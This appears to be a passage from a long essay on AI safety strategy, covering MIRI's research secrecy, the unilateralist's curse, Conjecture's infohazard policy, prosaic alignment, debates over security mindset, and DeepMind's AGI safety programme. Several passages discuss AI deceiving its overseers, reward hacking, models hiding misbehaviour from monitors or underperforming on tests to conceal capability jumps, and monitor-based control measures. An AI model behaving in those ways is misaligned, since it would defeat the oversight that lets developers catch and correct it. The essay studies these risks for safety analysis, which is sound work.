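The one-year estimate matters a great deal. If builders could use an AGI safely as soon as it worked, a leak at that point would do much less harm, and a lead of a few weeks might be enough. If they needed five years, hardly any realistic lead would cover it. Yudkowsky's grades for resources follow from his own guess. He grades a project "improving" if it can get things done a year ahead of the field and "adequate" if it is two years ahead of everybody. Coral's minimum delay for careful work is at most two years, so an adequate lead would cover it but might leave no time to spare.

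If the careful project needs 1,000 person-years of work, the 10% figure means that a group with its ideas would need 100, which fifty people could finish in two years if they divided the work perfectly. They would still need computers, which they wouldn't get from a leaked idea. Knowing which approach works would plausibly save effort, because the group could skip the ones that don't, but the figure could easily be 50% instead of 10%, and then the same fifty people would need ten years.

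The weakest step may be the one about stripping the safeguards. It assumes that safety is something a thief can remove and still have a working AGI. That fits a system whose builders have deliberately held it back. It fits less well if alignment is mostly a matter of how the builders trained the system, because a thief who wants a different system then has to do some of the training again. (Yudkowsky would probably answer that the thief doesn't need to get anything right, since almost any unaligned AGI will do.)

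Yudkowsky also thought that Musk had already spoiled the best chance of such a lead. As he understood it, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been trying to get far enough ahead to have time for safety. Then Musk, in Yudkowsky's words, "started an openness fad and an arms race" and "probably got us all killed". This argument supports secrecy only for a project that would use the time well, because secrecy also protects the lead of a careless one.

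### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Soares called MIRI's work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. In the new projects, researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for a replacement for gradient descent that people could understand and align from the start. Soares expected most outsiders to find this work of academic interest at best, and said the new algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon.

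Several of Soares's reasons for keeping the results private have nothing to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining results took time away from producing new ones. The results were also rough. He compared them to the journals of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism by intuition and recorded it in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could happily wait for the condensed version. MIRI's best-known recent result, logical induction, was a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Practising AI researchers had no use for it, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood the purpose of the research.

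Soares also wanted his staff to concentrate. He wrote that people don't notice how much effort they put into imagining how their work will look to others until they spend a long time in a closed room where nobody will share anything. He did not consider this a major reason by itself, but Ben Pace found it the persuasive part. Commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the LessWrong post that linked to the announcement, Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on learning to be alone. Pace also thought that being closed by default was a very bad way to build up a field.

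Researchers who expect to publish can become too cautious about which ideas they explore. At MIRI, they have to ask whether each new idea might one day help somebody build a more powerful system. Answering that takes a lot of thought, and Soares reported that people, himself included, were flinching away from the ideas instead. He feared that the area they avoided might contain most of the deep insights they were looking for. Under the new policy, they could tell their colleagues first and consider the consequences before anybody published. Researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room.

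This is weak evidence, because it consists of staff's accounts of their own thinking, and people can enjoy a retreat without discovering more. But Davidmanheim, another commenter under Bensinger's post, described the same problem in biosecurity, where people also have to keep what they think about separate from what they discuss, and said this was a real burden. It applies to closed organisations too, because the policy lets staff speak freely with colleagues, but they still have to be careful what they say to everybody else.

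### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares claimed that nobody could tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas were dangerous, and he used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate the possibilities.

An ordinary computer program stores a number such as the square root of 2 as an approximation, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the program stores a lower and an upper bound instead, which show how wrong the answer can be. For a number between 2 and 2.1, it reports that the square root lies between 1.414 and 1.450. The method doesn't speed up the calculation, so publishing it doesn't risk helping others build faster AI. If alignment research mostly yields ideas like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers adopt them.

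A theory of how to build AI that people can align might advance capabilities years later, by a route that no one foresees. Probability theory had this sort of effect on machine learning. You cannot recognise a cat with probability theory alone, and somebody can program a network that recognises cats without thinking much about the theory. But researchers relied on it when they discovered modern machine learning, and they still use it to think about their algorithms. Soares concluded that MIRI should be slow to release results, and that some of the delays might be very long.

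The argument is strongest if AGI is a long way off. If deep learning was already close to producing AGI in 2018, MIRI's ideas had little time to affect capabilities and would mostly have influence by being used directly on deep-learning systems. So the staff who expected AGI soonest had the least to fear from publishing, although they were also under the most time pressure. Soares wrote that people at MIRI disagreed about the timing, and that he would not commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

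Keeping a result private also left MIRI free to publish it later, when it had a better idea of where the result led, or to share it only with other closed safety groups. Soares admitted that the later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely it is that somebody has wasted effort rediscovering it.

### What Soares expected it to cost

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

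- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and other scientists.
- Donors would see less of the work, so money would be harder to raise.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and would strain relations with other people.

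MIRI would try to offset some of the losses in recruitment. He was not very worried about slowing other people down, since few of them seemed to benefit from MIRI's ideas. He thought MIRI would probably have to accept the other three drawbacks in full. Those drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier, when it needed money more and did more outreach.

Readers thought of people Bensinger had left out, who are also the people a small institute most needs to hire. Donald Hobson commented under the post that someone who might join MIRI in five years is probably reading its existing work now, to see whether they can do it. He suggested posting rough notes online once MIRI was confident that they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, said it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI had already found, though he could see why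 it had chosen secrecy.

Despite all this, Soares forecast a "significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research from working in private. Testing that forecast would require knowing how fast the same people would have worked in public. MIRI's leaders lost confidence in the institute's research two years later. That is discouraging, but it doesn't show that secrecy was at fault, because difficult research can also fail when it is done in public.

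### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten researchers know about a result that would do harm if it got out. All of them want what is best for the world, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty researchers, it is about 88%.

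Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N people has a probability p of misjudging a harmful step as a good one, and any of them can take it alone, the probability that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased and the group's average judgment is excellent, because the outcome depends on its most optimistic member.

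In their model, two people who can each act alone should do so only if the step looks better than neutral by about half the typical error in judging it. With four people, the margin rises to the full typical error. Voting would be simpler, and if the ten researchers published only when at least six agreed, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%.

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Ten colleagues who read the same papers and eat lunch together tend to make the same ones. If they always agreed, the chance of publication would be 10% however many there were, and a vote would not help. For a real research group, the figure is presumably in between.

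Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. One small magazine was enough to reveal a secret that four governments had decided to keep. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether this did harm.

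MIRI's policy addresses the unilateralist's curse inside MIRI, because one optimistic researcher can't post a result on their own. It does nothing about people elsewhere who have had the same idea. If ten laboratories each find a harmful result and each decides alone whether to publish, the least cautious laboratory decides for everybody, just as the least cautious of ten researchers would. Biologists once solved this problem for a whole field. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on guidelines.

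The same mathematics can count against secrecy. Suppose any of ten people can block the release of a useful, harmless result, and each has a 10% chance of being needlessly alarmed by it. At least one of them will then block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues counted this as another form of the unilateralist's curse and compared it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* also doubts that history supports its case for conformity. It concedes that progress quite often came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them, and it discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, goes further. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would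 only hold them back more. It says that people who want somebody not to act should point to a specific harm.

The author made an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where people widely understand the dangers. That exception fits alignment research poorly, since Soares wanted secrecy because he could not name the specific harm. But the curse is worst where people are most likely to misjudge, and Soares was describing a field in which nobody judges well. Bostrom and colleagues also pointed out that scientists win honours by being first. Their model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, so a researcher who needs publications is more likely to release a harmful result than the 10% in the example suggests.

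### A policy for everyday use

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) shows how such secrecy works day to day. Conjecture, an alignment startup, published the policy partly so that others could hold it accountable. It defined an infohazard as information that would bring AGI closer by making careless groups more capable.

Every project at Conjecture is secret, private or public. The company keeps a list of the people who know about each secret project. It shares private projects with particular groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, and anybody may hear about public ones. When a project starts, its leader and an infohazard coordinator discuss what it covers, what people have already written down and who needs to know, and then choose a level. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the company's head. Anybody could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy had to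 agree unless he could show a good reason not to.

Under Conjecture's policy, a member who wants to let somebody new into a secret must first talk to the project leader and then tell everyone already on the list, so that they can object. Leahy settles any objection and can veto a newcomer even if everybody else accepts them. Making a private project public is harder, because all of its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders have to agree. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and had Yudkowsky in mind as one of them. Anybody who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior managers, but staff who admit to an honest mistake can expect leniency.

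The company justified the lists with arithmetic. If 30 people each have a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. If only five people know and each is 95% reliable, the chance is 77%. This is the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse, with carelessness in place of misjudgment.

Conjecture took a broad view of what could do harm. Its staff were not even to let outsiders know that the company was interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because that might draw attention to the technique. The practical advice is that staff should be careful about sharing Google Docs files, which keep deleted text in their history, and should resist bragging to romantic interests.

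Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy would be unpleasant. Many of its employees had moved from abroad and socialised mostly with colleagues, usually by talking about their projects. Somebody who can't do that may become isolated, and isolated people are more likely to let a secret slip. Conjecture therefore considered giving everyone at least some work that wasn't secret, and two colleagues volunteered as confidants. It also wanted nobody to lose social standing for keeping a secret, which would remove the personal penalty that Yudkowsky described under token closure.

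On paper, Conjecture's policy comes close to Yudkowsky's adequate closure. It doesn't protect against spies, a problem Conjecture left for later policies. Because every member must agree to publication, a single objection will sometimes keep harmless work private. The policy also offers little help with the judgment that worried Soares. Its examples of infohazards all concern faster training, which is easy to recognise. Staff are told to treat doubtful cases as dangerous and to ask the project leader or the coordinator, but neither can judge an insight whose uses nobody can foresee.

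### If somebody else will publish it anyway

Yudkowsky's sceptical colleague expects somebody else to publish a similar idea within six months, and may well be right. Withholding the idea still delays its publication by six months, and a project with several such ideas can gain more than six months.

How long secrecy about several ideas delays a rival depends on how the ideas fit together. Suppose that a rival needs ten ideas, that outsiders take six months on average to find each one, and that an idea nobody has found yet is equally likely to turn up in any given month. If outsiders look for all ten at once, the rival has to wait for the last one, which takes about 18 months on average. If nobody can start on an idea before finding the previous one, the average is five years. Soares believed that his kind of research was like this, since some confusions can't clear up until others have.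 But if a rival can find substitutes for most of the ideas, or needs only one of them, the delay falls to about six months.

The colleague also assumes that the next person to have the idea will publish it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but he decided to tell nobody. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others also kept quiet. When the war began, Rotblat thought the Germans might be working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's own bomb project. Several people had the idea and it went unused for a while, but one scientist's worry about a rival was enough to end that.

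Keeping an idea secret for even six months can be useful if the project spends that time finding out where the idea leads. If the idea turns out to be harmless, the project can still publish it, but it cannot make the idea secret again after publishing.

One measure of how quickly others catch up with the leading AI companies is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six when the open model had to score higher than the closed one.

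Other estimates of the gap are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page which collects its findings, reports an average of about three months from an October 2025 study, and six to seven months for hacking ability from an October 2026 study. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap in hacking at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, tested one of the same open models, GLM-5.2, and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

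A company that sells access to its best model but keeps the model itself private can expect a free rival of similar ability within about half a year. That is well short of the year or more that Yudkowsky wanted, which should worry anyone who hopes ordinary commercial secrecy will provide that much time.

These figures are a much less clear guide to how fast others rediscover ideas. A developer can match a closed model's scores without learning how it works, for instance by training on its answers or by using published research that has little to do with it. The figures also measure the gap from the closed model's release, though its developer may have had the important idea a year earlier. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best systems. A project that released nothing, as Yudkowsky's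 might, wouldn't give its rivals answers to train on or scores to aim for.

None of these studies measured what would have happened if the leading companies had published everything. Secrecy accounts for most of the four-month gap if publishing would have cut it to two weeks, but for none of it if a shortage of chips would have kept the followers four months behind anyway. Yudkowsky's argument is also about the lead over the nearest careless competitor, which may be only a few weeks if that competitor is another closed company.

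## The case for ordinary engineering and learning from failure

Coral wants a developer to have a sound safety-story from the start and to put someone with a rare talent in charge of it. Many alignment researchers think an AGI project can manage without either. They would train systems with today's methods, look hard for failures, and fix what they find. Few think this will be easy, and most want to borrow something from computer security.

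### Starting from today's methods

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later ran a team at OpenAI, wrote that developers might build AGI by giving known learning methods a lot of data and computing power, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI and put its chance above 10%. His approach, prosaic alignment, is to try to align such a system without new theoretical foundations.

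Christiano's example was an organisation run by a prosaic AI. The AI would be trained to maximise profit through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to do more of whatever earned it a numerical reward. It might outperform human companies at making widgets, influencing governments and extorting people. The organisation's shareholders could count on the benefits only while they controlled the AI's hardware and reward. Christiano thought nobody had a method ready for training the AI to represent the shareholders' interests instead, and he doubted that building the system would teach anyone how.

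So he disagreed with people who wanted to leave the problem until AGI arrived. He calculated that knowing the design in advance could speed up alignment work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. If researchers prepare for a design that has a 25% chance of being the right one, certainty would make them only four times as productive, even if their work is useless for every other design.

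Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that nobody can solve a problem, just as it is hard to show that nobody can break into a system, because you have to rule out every possible way of doing it. If somebody did show that prosaic AGI can't be aligned, people would at least know that they had to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

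Christiano also wanted aligned systems to stay competitive. Developers could control an unaligned AI by handicapping it, but anyone who handicapped their AI less would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might soon overtake the developers who complied. He expected alignment to take additional work, but hoped that this work would be "sublinear", meaning that it grows more slowly than the work of building the system. If it grew with the square root, for instance, a system that took 100 units of work would need another 10, or 10%, and one that took 10,000 would need another 100, or 1%. Coral's minimum delay is the kind of burden he wanted to avoid, because developers who refuse to accept it get ahead.

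### Hackers as an early warning

In *Security and Alignment*, another of his essays, Christiano wrote that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", a line quoted in the LessWrong post *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*. He also claimed the reverse, and gave two reasons. First, an AI system that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable under attack. Second, if AGI is going to fail badly by itself one day, an attacker will probably cause the same failure first.

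The second reason supports the case for learning from failure. Suppose an AI that buys office supplies might eventually discover how to mislead the manager who approves its orders. If Christiano is right, some supplier will probably trick a weaker version into doing so years earlier, and the developer can study that case. But this only works for flaws that human attackers are clever enough to find and have a reason to exploit.

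In an exchange of comments with Christiano, Wei Dai said he hoped that controlling AI would not require robustness to literally every hostile input. Christiano would settle for withstanding adversaries no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power, since a much smarter adversary could always break in physically. Normal security holes bothered him because an attacker doesn't have to be much smarter than the defender to use them.

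He hoped to reach high security through steps that each multiplied the difficulty of an attack. Ten doublings make an attack 1,024 times as hard, whereas adding the original difficulty ten times makes it only 11 times as hard. He thought this would probably work only if the first system was already fairly secure, so that random inputs rarely made it fail. Coral's complaint about seven keys on one disk applies here, because an attacker could get past all the steps by using a single flaw that survived them.

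### Small failures first

Yudkowsky's case for caution is strongest if AI becomes powerful suddenly. In a "slow takeoff", capabilities instead grow gradually over several years. The name is a little misleading because, as Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds argues, a slower takeoff means faster progress, since useful AI would already be changing the world before anybody built a superintelligence.

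In 2018 Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah, graduate students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, discussed whether a slow takeoff makes security mindset less important. They used the term a little differently from Yudkowsky, to mean wanting proofs that a system will behave well and working on a problem as soon as someone can explain why it will arise.

Shah agreed that a security mindset is right when something is optimizing against you, and that more of it makes a system safer at any given level of capability. But he didn't think anyone had time to prove a system aligned before the first dangerously powerful one arrived. He would rely on testing AIs, monitoring their thoughts, confining them and having people try to make them misbehave. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, he expected it to show up in the weakest system that had it and do very minor damage. Developers could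 then switch the system off, write a new test and fix the problem.

Filan replied that the tests need security mindset because the AI may be trying to pass them, and the developers are trying one thing after another until something passes. Shah accepted both points. He was less sure that monitoring needs the same rigour, since anyone who could read another person's mind would not need a formal theory to notice a plan to take over the world. Filan thought that if you could hear Stalin's inner voice, you might hear a lot about helping the workers of the world and very little about personal power.

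They also disagreed about how close competitors would be to the leading group. Filan expected several to be close behind. He thought that if the leader neglected security mindset, its AI probably wouldn't work and the next group would overtake it, until some group either took enough care or did unacceptable damage. Shah expected large gaps between the groups because they have unequal resources and share little. Filan found this convincing at the time, but the short lag that Epoch AI measured between closed and open models seems to fit his original view better.

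Shah and Filan disagreed most clearly about when to work on inner alignment, the problem that a system can learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Shah thought that if the problem was serious, people would find out within about five years, and that work done before anyone had a concrete example was worth 10–20% of work done afterwards. Filan doubted the numbers and thought that builders have to get some things right from the beginning. Even if Shah's numbers are right, waiting makes sense only if enough time is left once the example appears.

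### What a warning might look like

A reader of their transcript asked for an example of such a warning, and Shah made one up. A company trains a language model to take orders and payment in restaurants. Customers discover that if they mention a recent break-up, the AI gives them a free meal. It keeps doing this while the company loses millions of dollars. In training it could influence tips but not prices, so it came to value tips a hundred times as much as other money, and customers who feel guilty about a free meal tip well. Engineers take the system down and find the cause after a few months, and the case becomes a well-known lesson in how training can give a model the wrong goal.

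The reader worried that a few months was too long, and that companies might settle for cheap fixes. Shah said his view depended heavily on the speed of takeoff. He had once put the chance of doom at about 80% for the fast takeoff that others describe, as far as he could make sense of it. But he didn't think a huge jump in computing power was a likely way to get one. A company that wants to train a system with 10,000 times the previous computing power can first train one with 100 times the previous computing power, which adds only 1% to the cost.

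The reader then imagined a company whose new model is far better than any before it. MIRI warns that the model may already be deceiving its makers, but the company deploys it anyway because no smaller disaster has happened yet. Shah found this likely and said he would probably side with the company. He added that he would use the trend only to argue that the new model couldn't cause an existential catastrophe, and wouldn't expect to use it to argue that the model was honest. This is a large concession, because learning from failure works worst when a system hides its failures.

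Christiano has been more optimistic about this. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in models too weak to do much harm. Reward hacking is when a system earns its reward in a way its makers didn't intend. If deception turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that they could study it the same way.

The need to learn from real deployment may also slow development. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents must fail in real conditions before developers can correct the failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. This delay supports Shah's argument if the developer waits, but a competitor in a hurry can tolerate more failures.

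The internet is a less encouraging precedent. Its designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and after decades of patches it is still not secure. Society has lived with that because most of the failures have been tolerable. One reader who disagreed with the optimists wrote that weak systems fail safely because they are weak, just as an angry kitten won't kill you but an angry tiger might.

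### Pope's case that training is not an attack

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope's reply to a podcast interview, argued that computer security was the wrong comparison even for powerful AI. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, pointed out that most fields of human work are unlike security, which is partly why people find its habits of thought so strange.

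Pope thought machine learning was particularly unlike computer security. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network, or join parts of two trained models without retraining them, and lose little performance. Swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense, and at worst a serious security hole. For example, adding the salt after hashing a password instead of before makes the salt nearly useless. But these examples show only that networks tolerate clumsy changes, not that they tolerate deliberate attack. Pope noted that ChatGPT kept nearly all ordinary conversations within the intended limits but quickly failed against a clever user.

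His main argument is that AI training lacks the adaptive attackers that make security hard. Attackers adapt to a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks, and soon it blocks almost none. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't change in response to the method. Users do attack deployed models, but in his words, "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself." He thought developers needed an AI that avoids inputs that would corrupt it, as decent people avoid situations in which they would behave badly. He considered this far easier than making an AI immune to every possible input.

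Pope is right that nothing in the training procedure adapts to the method, but a 99% success rate may not be enough. If developers train 100 powerful systems and each has an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one bad system is about 63%. That would be acceptable if people could notice and contain a bad system, as Shah expected in a slow takeoff, but 99% is far too low if one bad system is enough for a disaster. Pope's argument therefore also needs the argument from gradual progress.

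He also wrote that nobody would raise a child with a security mindset, and he made up a title for a parenting book about proving that your children will have exactly the goals you intended. Parents do have the advantage that a child who turns out badly is usually no more powerful than other people.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics hold him to the standards of computer security. People in that field often expect anyone who reports a flaw to supply a working attack, and one commenter under Pope's post called this the field's real mindset. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, similarly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares fill their book with vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. It is fair to ask for a demonstration when a researcher can build a small, safe one, but nobody can reasonably demand a full demonstration of human extinction.

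### Optimization without an enemy

Yudkowsky's side can answer Pope with Coral's point that optimization pressure can arise without an enemy. *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped found, similarly warns that something smarter than its makers may optimize its goal in clever ways they did not foresee.

Training can exert this pressure before any clever system exists. Developers often use a second model to judge the main one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, calls this second model a helper. Suppose the helper wrongly gives high marks to confident answers with invented references. The main model happens to produce a few, the helper rewards them, and training makes them more common. Gradient descent has then moved the main model towards a flaw in the helper without any intent to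 do so. The piece rated several popular alignment methods by how able and how motivated the main model would be to exploit the helper. It rated many as high-risk and none as risk-free, though the ratings were subjective.

Pope's own advice for avoiding bad values was to not reward an AI for bad actions. He conceded that this isn't easy, partly because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. FAR AI was worried about the same weakness.

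His defenders can still reply that a model shaped by a flawed reward is not an enemy. It may habitually invent references without looking for new ways to fool people. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, has argued that rewards change how a system thinks but don't necessarily make it want more reward. Christiano agreed that a system can earn a lot of reward without trying to. But he saw a huge gap between saying that rewards have unpredictable effects and knowing how to use them to carry out human wishes.

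When a commenter objected that security differs from other software engineering because the system "is thinking back", Pope answered that the laws governing training are not thinking back. He accepted that a misaligned AI would be, and that security mindset would then be appropriate. He and Yudkowsky both want to avoid creating such an AI, and he thought the real disagreement was about how hard that is. (According to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a LessWrong post, even a useful AI needs extra protection if other, much more powerful optimizers are around to exploit it.)

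So the disagreement is mostly about whether the trained system itself searches for holes. Training does search for them, but ordinary engineers can respond by improving the helper and checking the grades it gives. They need the full security mindset if the trained system searches too, and only evidence about actual systems can show how often that happens.

### DeepMind's programme

Shah later joined Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe a research programme for making AGI safe with methods that fit current AI development. Their position is closer to Filan's than Shah's was in 2018. For most risks, they still recommend deploying a technology in stages, watching for harm and then fixing it. They reject this approach for harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity, because responding after such harm occurs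 would be too late. They cite the Manhattan Project physicists, who had to show by calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

They also distinguish between mistakes and misalignment. If an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance, it has made a mistake, and ordinary testing works well against mistakes. If an AI gives a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong, it is misaligned, and DeepMind's researchers treat it as an adversary. (They use "know" very broadly, so that it covers a bias the model has picked up by instinct.)

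They want two lines of defence. The first is to train a model with the right goals. Since humans may not be able to judge the work of a more capable AI, one proposal has two copies of the model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second is to assume that the first has failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. Developers limit what it can access, log what it does, and run it in a hardened environment. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

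Coral would approve of several other practices. DeepMind's researchers want testers to attack the assumptions behind a safety plan. Testers who act as outside attackers may get full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the extra effort real attackers could put in. Developers may also want to avoid training a model on its monitor's verdicts, since the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. For each system, developers would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. This is close to Coral's safety-story, but for current models the argument is that they couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried. DeepMind's researchers expect that this argument may soon stop working.

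The programme rests on five stated assumptions:

| Assumption | What DeepMind does because of it |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach of learning and search with ever more computing power | Designs safety measures that fit today's training methods |
| AI will not stop improving at the human level | Uses AI to help people oversee AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but by 2030 is plausible | Prefers measures that a developer can put in place quickly |
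| AI may speed up AI research, which then speeds up further | Expects to hand more safety work to AI |
| Capabilities will grow without large jumps, given steady growth in computing power, data and research effort | Prepares for the next few steps and defers the rest |

A security-minded critic would have little objection to the middle three assumptions, because if one of them is false, DeepMind will only have prepared more than it needed to. But the safety of the system depends on the first and last being true.

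Shah and colleagues expect little harm if progress under the current approach stalls, but they concede that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new approach replaced it. A critic would like plans that don't assume the current approach will continue, but it is hard to design safeguards for an AI when nobody knows how it will work. MIRI's search for new foundations was partly an attempt to avoid this problem by choosing the approach.

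### The assumption of no large jumps

DeepMind's researchers support the last assumption with evidence from past models. One study they cite could predict overall scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points for a system trained with ten times the computing power. Individual skills are less predictable. They found a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step of roughly ten times the computing power or more, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a puzzle about hindsight. The researchers can accept surprises only if they are rare, not too large, and confined to narrow skills. A jump in one skill worries them less because a plan that could do severe harm requires reliable performance on many tasks.

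The assumption doesn't guarantee much time, because it concerns progress for a given amount of computing power, data and research, not progress per year. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, ten years' worth of improvement in that year would still count as continuous. Whether research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers depends on a ratio, r, which measures how strongly research effort improves software compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the central estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. If research did accelerate, a repair that takes engineers a few months, as in the restaurant story, might come too late unless AI sped up the repair as well.

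Smooth progress doesn't guarantee visible failures either. A model's ability to hide what it is doing can also improve smoothly, and at some point its overseers will catch fewer failures because it hides them better. The monitors may improve too, but DeepMind would then be relying on them to stay ahead of the model, and average test scores don't show whether they do.

A developer could use Yudkowsky's automatic pause, which halts training whenever scores on a broad set of tests rise by more than the forecast allowed. The developer would then rely less on the assumption that capabilities won't jump, though a model that deliberately did badly on the tests could still hide a jump.

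A critic would also object that DeepMind's programme does not directly address goal drift, in which a model thinks its way to new concepts while in use and its goals change as a result. The researchers judged that current models were far too weak at learning in use for this to happen. They cited the design of current networks and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Taylor (2016), a MIRI research agenda, had warned against this sort of reasoning, calling alignment methods unsatisfactory in the long term if they depend on a system's inability to come up with a particular strategy. Little more than a year after DeepMind's judgement, one of its reasons for putting the problem off no longer held, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). A high score doesn't show that a model's goals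 will drift, and DeepMind's researchers had said that developers should keep monitoring this ability.

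## The case for open research

Critics can check DeepMind's five assumptions against events only because Shah and colleagues published them. Many researchers think such checking makes AI safer, and would want it even if openness did nothing to speed up science. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called the benefits of open-source AI "overwhelming" and listed safety among them, in a statement reproduced by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. He was referring to models that anyone can download, but people defend publishing research on similar grounds.

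The security engineers whom Yudkowsky admires have a tradition of openness themselves, and it doesn't sit easily with his advice to keep research closed.

### Assuming that the enemy has the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how their cipher works. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that cryptographers have followed this advice ever since. Only the key has to stay secret. Users can change a stolen key in minutes, whereas replacing a stolen design may take years.

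A designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle while keeping a system private, by asking whether it would hold if the plans leaked. But in practice cryptographers do publish, because the best way to find out whether a cipher can withstand a well-informed enemy is to let well-informed people attack the design.

In MIRI's first dialogue, Amber is surprised that Coral doesn't put more emphasis on peer scrutiny. Coral accepts its value but considers it part of ordinary paranoia. She says any competent programmer asks skilled people to look for flaws in a bright idea, because they may approach it differently or know standard techniques. The people who need this most are those she calls happy innocents, who can't imagine their own system failing.

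Coral's example of their work is a cipher called Fast XOR, which repeats the password along the whole message and combines the two bit by bit. Anyone who can guess part of the message, such as a standard greeting, can combine the guess with the scrambled text and read off the password. Coral imagines asking the inventor what could go wrong, and he worries that his cipher is so strong that anyone who loses the password will lose the data forever.

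Coral may be right that peer attack is the easier half of security, but a project still needs it. When Amber asks how Coral knows she has the deeper skill rather than overrating herself, Coral mostly warns against underconfidence and doesn't offer a test. Attacks by outsiders would be one, but a closed project has only attacks by colleagues, who work for the same people and have probably absorbed the same assumptions.

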